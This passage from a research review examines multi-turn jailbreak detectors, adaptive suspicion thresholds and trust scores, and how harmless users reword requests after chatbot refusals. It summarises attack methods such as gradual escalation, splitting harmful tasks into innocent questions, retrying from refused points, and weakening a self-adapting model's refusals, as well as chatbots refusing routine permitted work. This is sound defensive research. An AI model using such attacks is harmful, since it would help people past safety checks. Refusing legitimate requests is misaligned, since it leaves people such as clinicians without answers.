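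A small signal remained, with an AUROC of 0.61 on the first two exchanges alone. Llama Guard 4, a newer version of Meta's classifier, scored 0.57 on all six exchanges and 0.49, no better than guessing, on the first four. But the signal is weak evidence for any decision about a user. The best classifier had a precision of 32% where the base rate was 22%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.7.

That ratio also applies only to telling successful attacks from failed ones, because the study contains no harmless conversations. It provides little evidence about repetition, because when a chatbot refused, the attacking program could delete the refused exchange and try again from the same point. Those refusals and the messages that prompted them are therefore missing from the recorded paths.

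Persistent users send more messages, so length could be a legitimate clue if attackers on a real service had longer conversations than other people. In these collections, though, the difference in length comes from how the researchers built or stopped the conversations. A detector trained on the PsychoPass attacks would learn to associate long conversations with failed attacks. One trained on CoSafe would learn to treat long conversations as suspicious, and could wrongly flag a novelist who spends forty messages on one chapter.

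Hu and colleagues found that their detector gave late turns up to 16 times as much weight in jailbreaks as in safe conversations, and concluded that it had learned to recognise escalation. The same doubt applies here, because short conversations have no late turns to weigh, so the ratio would also rise if the safe conversations in the sample were shorter. They added 278 long harmless conversations to the benchmark to control for length, but do not report how well length alone would have predicted which conversations were jailbreaks.

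### Harmless chats and attacks written by people

Mishra and colleagues also ran their detectors on about 1,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared, after removing any with unsafe keywords. The filter makes this an easy test, since it would probably exclude a conversation like the nurse's.

The results depended heavily on the threshold. With the threshold calibrated on CoSafe, the fixed-weight score flagged all 120 harmless chats in an earlier sample. With a threshold from the reworded CRA-Bench, it flagged none of the 1,000 chats, while CRA-Net flagged 20% and its adjusted version flagged none. For thresholds from the original wording, the paper reports inconsistent false positive rates, with 11.6% for CRA-Net and zero for the adjusted version in the text, but zero and 60% in the table.

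After the researchers added two more types of attack to the training data, CRA-Net flagged 80% of the harmless chats and the adjusted version flagged 100%. They therefore used the harmless chats to choose a new threshold, a method they recommend to anyone who deploys such a detector. At the new threshold, the adjusted version flagged no harmless chats and caught all the harmful test sessions.

That headline result calls for caution, partly because the same 1,000 chats were used to set the threshold and to count the false alarms. The threshold moved only from 0.476 to 0.492, so every harmless chat must have scored within that narrow band, and a slight change in the kind of chat could bring the alarms back. Recall also reportedly rose from 90% to 100% as the threshold went up, which is impossible if the scores and test sessions stayed the same. The 90% may have been the target from the validation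 set rather than a test result.

Mishra and colleagues tested detectors on the 750 gradual attacks from CoSafe, which they describe as human-written, and 222 harmless shared chats, all with three user turns. CRA-Net, which had trained only on synthetic sessions, reached an AUROC of 0.919. Llama Guard 3 reached 0.695, although it had been almost perfect on the synthetic sessions. Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier from Alibaba that reads the whole transcript, reached 0.997.

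On the new data, CRA-Net still tended to score attacks higher than harmless chats, but the threshold chosen on synthetic sessions was too high to catch most attacks. At that threshold, it caught 20.7% of the human-written attacks and wrongly flagged 1.8% of the harmless chats. Lowering the threshold enough to catch 90% of the attacks would have raised the false positive rate to 16.2%.

The fixed-weight score's result is another reason to doubt that CRA-Net detected harm. Its AUROC was 0.063 on the same data, so reversing the score would give 0.937, which is better than CRA-Net. The reversed score would rate conversations as riskier if they stay on one subject, as these attacks did, but many harmless conversations do too. The attacks and the chats came from different collections, so a detector could separate them by such traits without identifying what the users wanted.

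Another reason to doubt Qwen3Guard's result is that the paper lists a false positive rate of 100% for it at 90% recall. A detector with that rate could have an AUROC of at most 0.95, which is lower than the reported AUROC, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong.

### Choosing the moment to stop

A label for a whole conversation doesn't show at which exchange a detector should act. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to find the first exchange at which the chatbot's answer, combined with its earlier answers, would give a capable person enough information to cause harm. Blocking before that exchange interrupts a conversation that is not yet dangerous, while blocking after it is useless because the person already has the information.

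The monitor TurnGate reads the conversation, the latest question and the chatbot's draft answer before the user can see it. The draft matters because two users may ask the same questions and get different answers. If one chatbot offers a general overview and the other supplies the missing technical details, only the second answer needs blocking. A detector that reads only the users' messages cannot tell the two cases apart.

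Shen and colleagues trained TurnGate by rewarding it for letting harmless dialogues finish and for blocking harmful ones at exactly the right exchange. They penalized it for blocking harmless dialogues and for blocking harmful ones too early or too late. They tried several versions of the penalty for blocking too early. If the critical answer comes at the sixth exchange and TurnGate blocks the third, one version applies half the maximum penalty, another applies three quarters, and the strictest applies all of it.

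To get examples, Shen and colleagues had a program pursue 400 harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity by asking chatbots innocent-looking questions. Running it 20 times per goal produced 8,000 harmful dialogues, each with the critical exchange marked. The same program produced 8,000 harmless dialogues from 400 questions that use similar technical terms for safe purposes. They report that the detector TurnGate identified harmful intent substantially better than existing monitors, seldom refused harmless users, and also worked with other subjects, attack programs and chatbots.

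TurnGate's training is better suited to detecting tasks split into parts than repeated rephrasing. When a chatbot refused a question, the attacking program went back to an earlier point in the conversation and tried something else, and the dataset kept only the successful path. But when a person uses a real chatbot, the failed attempts stay in the conversation, where a monitor could use them.

The scoring rule also ignores such attempts. If the chatbot never reveals enough to cause harm, the dialogue has no critical exchange, and a block at any point counts as a false alarm. The man who asks four times how to read his former girlfriend's messages, and is refused each time, is therefore in the same class as the nurse. The rule makes sense for a monitor that can only withhold an answer and end the session, but acting sooner could be justified if the response were milder, such as a warning.

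## Experiments with systems that grow stricter as suspicion rises

An adaptive threshold lets a service act on early signs of harmful intent without ending the conversation. Its designer has to choose what lowers the threshold, how far it falls, which requests it affects, how long the change lasts and how a user can return to the normal threshold.

A system might lower its threshold after a flag, a rising score or a request repeated after a refusal. By Bayes' rule, the threshold should fall further when that evidence is stronger. The number of extra false alarms depends on how many harmless messages score between the old threshold and the new one. Suppose 1% of harmless messages score at least 0.7 and 4% score at least 0.5. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 then makes false alarms four times as common.

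A system can grow stricter about one kind of harm or about all of them. The man who wants to read his former girlfriend's messages might next ask how to track her phone, so there is good reason to examine his questions about surveillance more closely, but less reason to be stricter about his questions on medicines. Being stricter about every kind of harm can catch someone who switches from one kind to another, but it also means that one mistaken suspicion affects a user's questions on every subject.

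How long the system stays strict and what resets it matter most to people it has misjudged. The threshold can return to normal after a few harmless messages, after some time, or once a person has checked the case. Without such a rule, a false alarm lasts for the rest of the session, as in Ma and colleagues' system, which refuses everything after its first refusal.

### Undoing a mistaken detection

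*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) describes a defence for government chatbots that gives each session a trust level between 0 and 4. The level falls by 2 when the system detects manipulation and rises by 0.5 after a harmless message.

Suppose a woman whose trust level is 4 tells a benefits chatbot that someone has broken into her account, and the system mistakes this for manipulation. Her trust level drops to 2, and she needs four harmless messages to get back to 4. If she rewords the question and the system makes the same mistake again, her level falls to 0 and she needs eight harmless messages to get back to 4. A third mistake in a row doesn't lower her level further, because 0 is the minimum.

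CivicShield also keeps a risk score between 0 and 1, which recovers more slowly. Each detection adds 0.15, plus 0.03 for every manipulation detected in the session so far. Changes of topic and signs of escalation add more. If her messages resemble an attack closely enough to count in full, three mistaken detections in a row raise the score to at least 0.18, 0.39 and then 0.63. Each harmless message lowers the score by 0.03, so it takes 21 of them to get from 0.63 back to zero.

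Even that reduction applies only to messages with almost no resemblance to an attack. Under Patil's formula, any other message adds a further 0.03 to the risk score for each earlier detection, or half as much if the resemblance is slight. If the woman keeps discussing the break-in, her score can continue to rise without any new detection.

Patil proves that a harmless user's trust tends to rise as long as the system wrongly detects manipulation in fewer than 20% of harmless messages. Trust rises by 0.5 when the system judges a harmless message correctly and falls by 2 when it makes a mistake, so at 20% the gains and losses are equal. At 10%, trust rises by an average of 0.25 per message (0.5 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.1). But each user's trust depends on the error rate for their own messages. If the detector misreads a user's question and all its rewordings, that user's rate is far above 20%, however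 accurate the system is for everyone else.

An attacker can keep trust steady by sending four harmless messages after each detected one. Patil also derives a maximum length for an attack, but it covers only a single build-up of trust followed by an attack of constant intensity. Patil acknowledges that an attacker who adapts to the system's responses may get around it.

### When a flag becomes a block

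CivicShield lets a message through if none of its checks detects anything. One check compares the message's embedding with examples of hacking, prompt manipulation and data theft. If only this check detects something, and only once in the conversation, the system flags the message but still answers it. In the full design, several models would then check the reply, and a person would review the conversation later.

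The system blocks the message if it also matches a list of known jailbreak patterns, if the embedding check has flagged at least two messages in the conversation, or if the risk score is above 0.5. The refusal offers the user an alternative, such as a human agent or advice on rewording the question.

After one flag, a second flag from the same check is enough for a block. The first flag lasts the whole session, so a flag on message 3 still counts at message 30, although the user's trust may have recovered long before. If each harmless message independently had a 2% chance of a flag, 1.6% of 10-message conversations would get at least two flags, compared with 6% of 20-message conversations and 26% of 50-message ones. The risk is higher for someone who rewords a question, because the check tends to repeat its errors.

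### Simulated conversations and real prompts

Patil tested a prototype with four of the seven layers on 1,436 cases. The real prompts came from three public collections. HarmBench contains harmful requests, JailbreakBench contains both harmful and harmless ones, and XSTest checks whether a system overreacts to harmless prompts that sound harmful.

| Test cases | Number | Flagged or blocked | Blocked |
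|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated attacks, escalating over 10–15 messages | 40 | 100% | 100% |
| Simulated attacks, drifting over 18–25 messages | 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Simulated attacks, mixed methods | 20 | 90% | 90% |
| Simulated harmless conversations, 3–10 messages | 150 | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| HarmBench, harmful prompts | 416 | 71.2% | 16.8% |
| JailbreakBench, harmful prompts | 100 | 47.0% | 2.0% |
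| JailbreakBench, harmless prompts | 100 | 17.0% | 0% |
| XSTest prompts | 450 | 13.3% | 0% |

The other 130 cases were single prompts that Patil wrote. All the real prompts were also single messages, so they do not test whether a user can recover or whether flags build up.

Patil emphasises that the system wrongly blocked only 2.9% of the 720 harmless cases, which meets the target of less than 3%. But all 21 wrongly blocked cases were among the 150 simulated conversations, a rate of 14%. The other cases were single prompts, which could not collect two flags, so including them lowers the overall rate. Patil concludes that the system never blocks legitimate queries, which is true only of the harmless single prompts in the test.

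The XSTest result may also be flawed because Patil counted unsafe prompts as safe. Patil reports 450 safe prompts, but the full collection has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones included for contrast. If Patil used all 450, some of the prompts that the system seemed right to let through were harmful.

Accumulated flags probably played little part in most of the wrongful blocks. A separate anomaly detector reacted to 16 of the 150 harmless conversations. The share of prompts it reacted to equals the share blocked in both HarmBench (16.8%) and the harmful half of JailbreakBench (2.0%), so it apparently triggers blocks by itself, although Patil does not mention it in the rules for blocking.

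This detector measures six features of a conversation, including the number of messages, and reacts if any is more than two standard deviations above the average for the 150 harmless conversations. If those conversations were evenly spread between 3 and 10 messages, the limit for length is about 11. Every drifting attack had at least 18 messages, so length alone would have triggered the detector. A citizen who sends 12 messages about a complicated benefits claim would also trigger it.

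The risk score also caught all 70 escalating and drifting attacks, which is better evidence for accumulating suspicion. The embedding check caught 75% of the escalating attacks and 80% of the drifting ones. On average, the system first detected the escalating attacks at message 4.8, well before the harmful request at messages 9 to 12. However, Patil wrote these attacks, and the system detected 70% of the prompts Patil wrote in the style of JailbreakBench but only 47% of the real JailbreakBench prompts. Detection might drop similarly in conversations with real attackers.

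The results by subject show the risk of using one trust level for all subjects. The embedding check compares messages mainly with examples of computer attacks. The system detected all ten harmful JailbreakBench prompts about malware and hacking, but only three of ten about physical harm and two of ten about harassment. A citizen who reports a hacked account could therefore lose trust on every subject, while someone planning to harass a colleague might keep full trust.

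### Trust based on credentials or subject

Hu, Dong and Huang (2024), in *Trust-Oriented Adaptive Guardrails for Large Language Models*, start from the example of a fixed filter that keeps blocking a police officer's legitimate questions. Their trust score combines the user's past messages with credentials verified by an outside body. The system allows a sensitive request if the score reaches a threshold, such as 0.8.

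Leaving out a bonus for consistency, the part based on past messages is:

trust = (a + 1) / (a + n × b + 2)

Here a and b are the numbers of safe and unsafe messages, and n is the extra weight of an unsafe one. Older messages count for less and eventually drop out. If we ignore that decay and set n to 3 for illustration, ten safe messages give a score of 11/12, or 0.92. If the system then mistakenly labels one message unsafe, the score falls to 11/15, or 0.73. The user then needs five more safe messages to reach 0.8, and 33 in total to return to 0.92, unless the mistake drops out of the record first.

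The consistency bonus is larger when a new message resembles the user's earlier ones, so a near-identical rephrasing gets a larger bonus than a change of subject. Repetition therefore counts in the user's favour, the opposite of Corll's rule. A rephrasing can still lower trust overall if the filter also counts it as unsafe.

Verified credentials are more useful for someone like the nurse, because confirmation from her hospital is new evidence that does not depend on how she words her question. With the most reliable verifiers, the credentials alone determine the score. The user has to verify again after every ten high-risk requests, and if trust is too low, the system can end the session and lock the account until the user provides further verification.

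In one demonstration, the system gave detailed instructions for making explosives at a score of 0.95. Even if a user with a high score is a chemist, the answer is not safe if someone else obtains it. For potentially catastrophic topics, Hu, Dong and Huang suggest requiring a human expert's approval as well as a high score.

The tests used invented user profiles, 520 harmful prompts and 3,000 safe ones. The system granted highly trusted users access for 97.5% of sensitive questions in their own field and 0.8% of those outside it. This mostly tests whether the system becomes more lenient for recognised experts. In a separate simulation, trust fell when a user with weak credentials mixed jailbreak attempts with harmless questions, but the simulation did not include a harmless user who kept rewording a refused question.

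Sharma, Tapas and Patra (2026), in *Improving LLM Reliability Through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection*, adjust thresholds for both the subject and the user:

threshold = base + adjustment for the subject − adjustment for the user's trust

Unlike most scores in this field, the system's safety score is higher when the risk is lower. The system refuses when the score is below a threshold, so a higher threshold is stricter. The base threshold is 0.8, which rises to 0.95 for medicine and falls to 0.70 for creative writing before any adjustment for trust.

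Compared with a fixed threshold of 0.6, the adaptive version reportedly cut the false positive rate from 15% to 2% in medicine and from 25% to 3% in creative writing, and raised overall recall from 80% to 98%. The adjustment for medicine cannot explain the drop in that field, because raising the safety threshold from 0.6 to 0.95 should block more harmless questions. Either the adjustment for trust was large or something else differed between the two versions. Sharma and colleagues do not report the effect of trust separately.

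Their "repetition detector" compares the model's new reply with its recent replies and intervenes if the cosine similarity is above 0.9, to stop the model from getting stuck in a loop. It does not check whether users repeat a request. If a chatbot refused the nurse three times in the same words, the detector would react to the refusals, not to her questions.

### Responses short of a block

A detector with many false alarms can still be useful if its response barely affects harmless users. The mildest response is one the user does not notice. Yan and colleagues define a grey zone just below the limit of their CUSUM detector, where the system runs another check before it raises an alarm. CivicShield's flag is similarly mild because the user still gets an answer.

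A chatbot can also ask what the answer is for. If the nurse explains that she is caring for a patient, the chatbot may be able to give the information in a form that suits that purpose. It cannot verify her explanation, but asking for one does not treat her as a suspect.

Mishra and colleagues suggest a warning, added friction or a stricter policy for the rest of the session. Friction might mean a short delay or an extra confirmation. It slows an attacker who needs fifty attempts more than it slows a user who needs one answer, but it does little against a five-message attack. Sending the conversation to a more cautious model is milder than a block only if that model still answers harmless questions.

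Human review can correct errors that the software keeps repeating. Patil estimates that it would take 2 to 15 minutes per case, which may be acceptable for a benefits claim but not when a nurse needs to know a dose immediately. Mishra and colleagues also propose recording the signals that contributed most to an intervention, but not the thresholds, which would help an attacker. A reviewer could use this record to see that three alarms came from three versions of one question.

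The experiments above don't directly test any of these responses. Patil's figures cover flags and blocks, but not whether people with legitimate purposes eventually got their answers.

### When refusals produce the evidence

An adaptive threshold that tightens when users rephrase their requests can create a feedback loop. A stricter threshold causes more refusals, some of the refused users reword their requests, and the rewording tightens the threshold further.

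The nurse's messages scored 0.35, 0.42, 0.50 and 0.58. With a fixed threshold of 0.7, the classifier lets all of them through, although the chatbot itself refuses them. Suppose that each repetition of a refused request lowers the threshold by 0.1, starting with the repeated message. The threshold is then 0.6 for her second message and 0.5 for her third, so the classifier blocks the third. By her fourth message it is 0.4. If she gives up and asks about a different drug, the classifier will block that new question at a score of just 0.42 because of the original mistake. If she rewords that question too, the threshold falls to 0.3.

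The loop does not have to continue indefinitely, because people give up. Let q be the chance that a harmless user asks again after a refusal, and p the chance that the system refuses the new version. If both stay constant, the expected number of refusals, including the first, is:

1 / (1 − p × q)

Suppose a system refuses each request with probability p, and the person rephrases after a refusal with probability q. If q is 0.5, raising p from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the expected number of attempts from 1.4 to 1.8. For a more determined person, with q at 0.9, the same change increases it from 2.2 to 5.3. The loop of refusal and rephrasing therefore does the most harm to people who badly need an answer. It does more harm if the stricter threshold carries over to new subjects or later sessions.

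Stricter thresholds also make repetition weaker evidence, because the chatbot refuses more harmless users, some of whom then repeat their requests. In the earlier invented example, repeating a refused request had a likelihood ratio of 300 across all sessions when the chatbot refused a request in 1% of harmless sessions. If a stricter threshold raises that share to 5%, the ratio falls to 60. A system that keeps using the old ratio will overestimate the strength of the evidence fivefold.

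A designer can weaken the loop by counting all versions of one request as a single piece of evidence, limiting how far the threshold can fall, and ignoring repetition that follows a refusal caused by the lower threshold. CivicShield's first flag also helps because it does not trigger a refusal, so the user has no new reason to reword the message. But the advice to reword a question after a block can strengthen the loop, because the embedding check may flag the new message too, and the two earlier flags still count.

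These experiments cannot show how strong the loop is in practice. Patil's simulated conversations were scripted, so a block could not change what the user wrote next. Sharma and colleagues used prepared prompts instead of live users, and Hu, Dong and Huang used invented profiles. A useful test would randomly assign real users to a fixed or an adaptive threshold, then count refusals, rewordings and people who left without an answer.

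### Separating the threshold from the history

It is hard to say how much lowering the threshold contributes, partly because it can be equivalent to raising the score. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 because of earlier messages blocks the same messages as keeping it at 0.7 and adding 0.1 to each score. A detector that raises its scores based on the conversation history may therefore already do everything an adaptive threshold does.

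The two approaches differ when the lower threshold affects messages that the history would not make more suspicious, such as the nurse's later question about an unrelated subject, or when the threshold stays low after the evidence for it has faded. An experiment could compare three versions of a system: one that scores each message alone, one that includes the history in the score, and one that also lowers the threshold. Each version would need the same false positive rate on harmless conversations, because any detector catches more attacks if its operator accepts more false alarms.

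None of the systems in this section has been through that comparison. CivicShield's trust level very clearly separated harmless conversations, which ended at an average of 3.89, from escalating attacks, which ended at 0.03, but the rules that decided on blocks did not use it. Hu, Dong and Huang removed each part of the credential score in turn, but never the user's past messages. Sharma and colleagues changed the thresholds for subject and user at the same time.

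Yan and colleagues came closest to testing whether an adaptive threshold separates attackers from harmless users better than a stricter fixed threshold would. They removed CUSUM, a running total that works as an adaptive threshold, from their detector. But recall and the false positive rate both changed, so the experiment does not show which kind of threshold separates the two groups better.

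## How often harmless users repeat themselves and get flagged

Researchers have used two large collections of real conversations to study how often people repeat or reword a request. LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million conversations from a public website where people try out language models. WildChat holds conversations between a free chatbot running OpenAI's models and users who agreed to let researchers publish what they wrote.

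### Counting repeated requests by hand

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for messages in which users react to the chatbot's previous answer and sorted these reactions into five categories. In "repeat or rephrase", the user ignores the answer and explains again what they want. The others are correcting a mistake, pointing out a mistake without correcting it, asking for something that was missing, and praise.

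One of the researchers read the first 300 LMSYS conversations that had more than one user message. After removing any that were offensive, unsettling or not in English, 223 remained. They contained 101 reactions, of which 37 repeated or rephrased a request. These 37 came from at most 17% of the sampled conversations. Only about a third of conversations in the full collection have more than one user message, so the share of all conversations would be closer to 6%.

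A second person independently labelled 68 of the conversations. The two labellers' agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.65 for whether a message contained a reaction. When both found one, they chose the same category 79% of the time.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used the same categories but labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. In 30 of the 34 WildChat conversations, users reacted to the chatbot's answer in their second message. They also did so in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onward. Most of these reactions were negative, but negative reactions include corrections and requests for more detail as well as rewording. The LMSYS figures are harder to generalise because the study reused conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found a reaction.

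Agreement between readers, measured by kappa, was 0.70 for whether a message contained a reaction and 0.60 for its exact type. If careful readers who can see the whole conversation often disagree about what counts as rewording, a detector's count of repeated requests will be at least as uncertain. Language models did worse than the human readers. With the better of two sets of instructions, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the reactions that Liu and colleagues marked, and it was wrong about 39% of the messages it picked out.

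*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) draws finer distinctions between reformulations, repairs and restarts. A reformulation makes the same request in other words. A repair corrects a misunderstanding, such as when a user explains they wanted JavaScript, not Python. A restart abandons the conversation and begins again. A rule based on shared words could count a repair as a repetition if the user pastes the whole request again with one word changed. A detector that examines one session at a time cannot identify a restart.

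### Repetition as a way of working

Some users send near copies of the same prompt as a normal part of their job. *Exploring Prompt Engineering Practices in the Enterprise* (2024) examined sessions in which business users refined a prompt. In the median session, about nine in ten successive requests contained an edit. Most edits were small, and users typically spent about half a minute on each.

A 200-word prompt contains 198 runs of three words, so under Corll's repetition rule its author could change up to 21 well-separated words between versions and every version would still count as a near copy. If the author sent all the versions in one conversation, the proxy would block the fourth.

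Software developers often resend a request unchanged. *Understanding and supporting how developers prompt for LLM-powered code editing in practice* (2025) compared about 108,000 pairs of consecutive prompts to a code-editing tool and found that 20% of the pairs were identical. In rare cases, a developer sent the same prompt up to 13 times. The developers were probably dissatisfied with the tool's edit and hoped for a better one. Instructions such as "add null check" are too short for Corll's rule, but a rule without a minimum length would count them.

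People also repeat a request when they liked the answer. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) studies how users of story generators make branching edits to one base prompt to explore different versions of a story. A user who does this with a violent scene will send many similar messages that all have high risk scores.

### Rewording after a refusal

Most of the rewording in these collections is unrelated to refusals. Liu and colleagues took samples of 1,000 exchanges from those in which the user reacted badly, those in which the user reacted well, and exchanges chosen at random. Refusals made up about 2.5% of the chatbots' replies in LMSYS and less than 1% in WildChat, and were no more common before a bad reaction than before a good one. Users who reacted badly had usually received a poor answer. A rule that counts all repetition would therefore mostly flag dissatisfied users, and counting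 only repeats of refused requests would exclude most of them.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, examined what users do after a refusal in conversations whose first message scored above 0.01 on OpenAI's moderation classifier. That threshold is low enough that the sample mixes harmless and harmful requests, including both a medical exam question about a facial nerve and well-known jailbreak texts.

Kireyev grouped the conversations by model and source. In the 13 groups with enough data, the chatbot refused the first message in 22,242 conversations. The user wrote again in 3,046 of them, or 14%. A language model classified these follow-up messages and, for comparison, 2,000 that came after the chatbot had complied.

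| What the user's next message does | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retries or rewords the request (after an answer, also refines it) | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Uses jailbreak-style tactics, such as role-play or threats | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Starts a new topic | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complains without retrying | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Anything else | 4.3% | 1.9% |

After a refusal, plain retries were three times as common as jailbreak-style tactics. Staying with the same request does not distinguish refused users, because most users who got an answer also stayed with theirs. Manipulation is more distinctive, since it was three times as common after a refusal as after an answer. But Kireyev did not label users' intent, so the 58.3% includes both people with a legitimate purpose and people who politely asked again for something harmful.

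The percentages in the table leave out empty messages, which made up 13% of the follow-ups after a refusal and 41% of those in the group that used GPT-3.5 Turbo. Sending an empty message prompts the model to try again, a form of persistence that a rule comparing wording cannot detect. In a spot check, Kireyev found that the model often then produced what it had just refused.

Of all 22,242 refusals, about 7% led to a plain retry in the next message and about 2% to jailbreak-style tactics. The earlier example of Bayes' rule used invented figures, in which 20% of harmless users and 60% of harmful ones ask again. Both may be too high for a single conversation, since Kireyev's combined figure is about 9%. But how strongly asking again points to harmful intent depends on the ratio between the two groups' rates, which these data do not provide.

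Many users also retry in a new conversation. In Kireyev's largest group, 93% of conversations came from an internet address that appeared more than once. One user submitted the same jailbreak text in two conversations, dropped the one in which the chatbot refused and continued the other. Another did the same with a question about designing a game set in the Second World War. A detector would miss the repetition in both cases unless it linked conversations by user, and then it would find the same pattern in both.

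It can even be unclear whether the chatbot refused. Kireyev's two classifiers agreed on 89% of replies overall, but in one group of GPT-4o-mini conversations, the second classifier labeled as compliant 82% of the replies that the main label counted as refusals. Kireyev suggests that the model often refuses softly, perhaps by declining one thing and offering another. The choice of classifier would then heavily affect which users count as asking again after a refusal.

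### How people react to refusals

The same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another, because its replies vary by chance. Kireyev used this variation to estimate the effect of the refusal itself. In 7 of the 13 groups, a refusal reduced the user's chance of writing again by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Many users of both websites were enthusiasts and testers, so Kireyev warns against applying these numbers to ordinary consumer products.

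Refusals thus drive some people away, and those who remain are likely to be more determined. They may be attackers, but they may also be people like the nurse, who cannot go without the answer. The harmless users whom a persistence detector flags will therefore tend to be those with the most need.

The way a chatbot refuses also affects how people react. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people evaluated 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. Replies that gave general information without usable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals, while the reason for the request made almost no difference. The experiment measured opinions, so it does not show that people reword less after a partial answer. If they do, partial answers would weaken the feedback loop between refusals and rewording. But the nine models tested rarely gave such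 answers without special instructions.

*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations, found that users either escalate or give up when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word. It recommends acknowledging the user's point of view and offering a way forward. Some of the rising risk scores that a detector attributes to users may therefore result from the chatbot's own rigidity.

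Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, analysed 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates had sent over more than a year. Students who revised their prompts, expressed frustration or asked for clarification were more likely to stop using ChatGPT. Declining a task without trying it was associated with at least as large a drop in continued use as giving a wrong answer. These are correlations from a small group, but an escalation detector might flag the same pattern of rewording and frustration.

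### How often the refusal is a mistake

The number of legitimate users with a reason to persist depends on how often chatbots refuse them by mistake. Refusal counts from chat logs do not measure this directly because they include justified refusals. In the general WildChat traffic that Kireyev analysed, refusals made up 4.2% of replies from GPT-4o, 5.7% from GPT-4o-mini and 1.9% from GPT-4.1 mini. These rates are higher than the one Liu and colleagues found, but the two analyses covered different models and used different methods to identify refusals.

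Some refusals occur because the chatbot lack a capability, rather than because it isn't allowed to help. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found an explicit refusal in 138 of 450 WildChat conversations about programming, or 30.7%. That figure is too high for programming conversations in general because of how the researchers chose the sample. In one conversation, a user wanted to collect data from websites, and the model called this unethical instead of explaining that it had no internet access. Giving the wrong reason leaves the user unable to tell whether rewording would help, and it gives a persistence detector no sign that the request was harmless.

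Mistaken refusals can be very common in some kinds of work. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested openly available models on several tasks, including judging whether a text was offensive, a routine job for content moderators and hate speech researchers. When the instructions left room not to answer, Llama 2 13B refused 74% of the time, Llama 3 8B 55% and Gemma 2 9B 40%. Rewording the prompt made little or no difference to refusals on a task about the logical relation between two sentences. All three models are small and older, so these rates should not be applied to current chatbots.

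The study also found that whether a model refused the offensiveness task depended on the prompt's wording, so rewording is a sensible response to a mistaken refusal, as is sending the same words again. Kireyev found one request, for a cartoon episode in which a character hypnotises her cousin, in ten conversations. GPT-4 Turbo refused nine times and wrote the story once. If each attempt independently had a one in ten chance of success, someone who tried seven times would have a 52% chance of getting the story. Harmless users therefore have the same incentive to keep trying that Yang and colleagues described for attackers.

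The logs don't record users' occupations or first languages, so it is hard to tell how these rates differ for clinicians or people writing in a second language. Don-Yehiya and colleagues and Kireyev also kept only English conversations. The data may well include people who write English as a second language and reword their questions to make them clearer, but nobody can identify these people to check how often a detector would flag them.

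### Eleven checks on each of 400 sessions

*Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment that shows what can happen when a system tests ordinary conversations repeatedly. The paper studies chatbots that keep learning during a conversation by slightly adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, after each user message. An attacker can exploit this by sending messages that gradually weaken the model's tendency to refuse.

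Feng and colleagues adapted an existing detector that looks for this weakening. It uses 100 harmful requests with answers, and measures how much more likely the model has become to give each answer after an adjustment. It divides the average change by the standard deviation of the 100 changes and raises a flag if the result is above 0.770. Feng and colleagues took that threshold from other researchers, who had set it for a different way of adjusting a model.

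Feng and colleagues tested the detector on 100 attack sessions of twelve messages and 400 sessions built from the first twelve user messages of WildChat conversations, which they treated as harmless. The detector flagged none of the attacks when it compared the model at the beginning and end of a session, although 73 had succeeded. They then scored each of the eleven adjustments separately and kept the highest score. With the borrowed threshold, this method flagged 80% of the attack sessions and 81% of the harmless ones.

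A flag was therefore no evidence of an attack. If the eleven scores in a session had been independent, a false positive rate of 14% per adjustment would have flagged 81% of harmless sessions. But scores within a session are probably related, and the threshold may have been unsuitable for single adjustments, so repeated testing may not explain the whole result.

Feng and colleagues next used half of the sessions to choose a threshold that would flag at most 2% of harmless ones. The new threshold, 1.363, flagged no sessions, attack or harmless. When they raised the limit to 10%, the detector flagged 6 of the 50 attacks in the other half and 6 of the 200 harmless sessions. The scores of the two groups overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them well.

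This experiment monitored changes to a model's parameters, not whether users repeated or escalated their requests, so the 81% figure does not estimate how many persistent users a chatbot would flag. It illustrates the more general risk that a threshold chosen for one measurement can fail badly when a system applies it to the highest of many.

In the same study, a message classifier checked the first eleven messages of each attack one at a time. It flagged at least one message in all 100 attacks, on average by the seventh message. Feng and colleagues do not report how many of the 400 WildChat sessions the classifier flagged, though it would also have had eleven chances to flag each of those by mistake.

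### What a 1.2% false positive rate means for a flagged user

Corll's fixed rule had a recall of 90.8% and a false positive rate of 1.20%, counted by session. These two figures give its precision at any base rate, b:

precision = b × recall / (b × recall + (1 − b) × false positive rate)

In Corll's test, where 5.5% of sessions were attacks, a reported 81.5% of flags were correct. If one session in 1,000 were an attack, correct flags would make up 0.09% of all sessions and false flags 1.20%, so only about 7% of flags would be correct, as mentioned earlier.

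| Attacks as a share of all sessions | Precision | False flags for each correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 81.5% | 0.2 |
| 1% | 43% | 1.3 |
| 0.1% | 7% | 13 |
| 0.01% | 0.7% | 132 |

If one in 1,000 sessions is an attack, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, a thirteenth of the measured rate, with no loss of recall, for half of all flags to be correct. To be reasonably confident that the true rate was below 0.09%, a developer would need to test the detector on about 3,300 harmless sessions, even if it flagged none of them.

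At a precision of 7%, a service that closed accounts after a flag would punish about 13 harmless users for every attacker.

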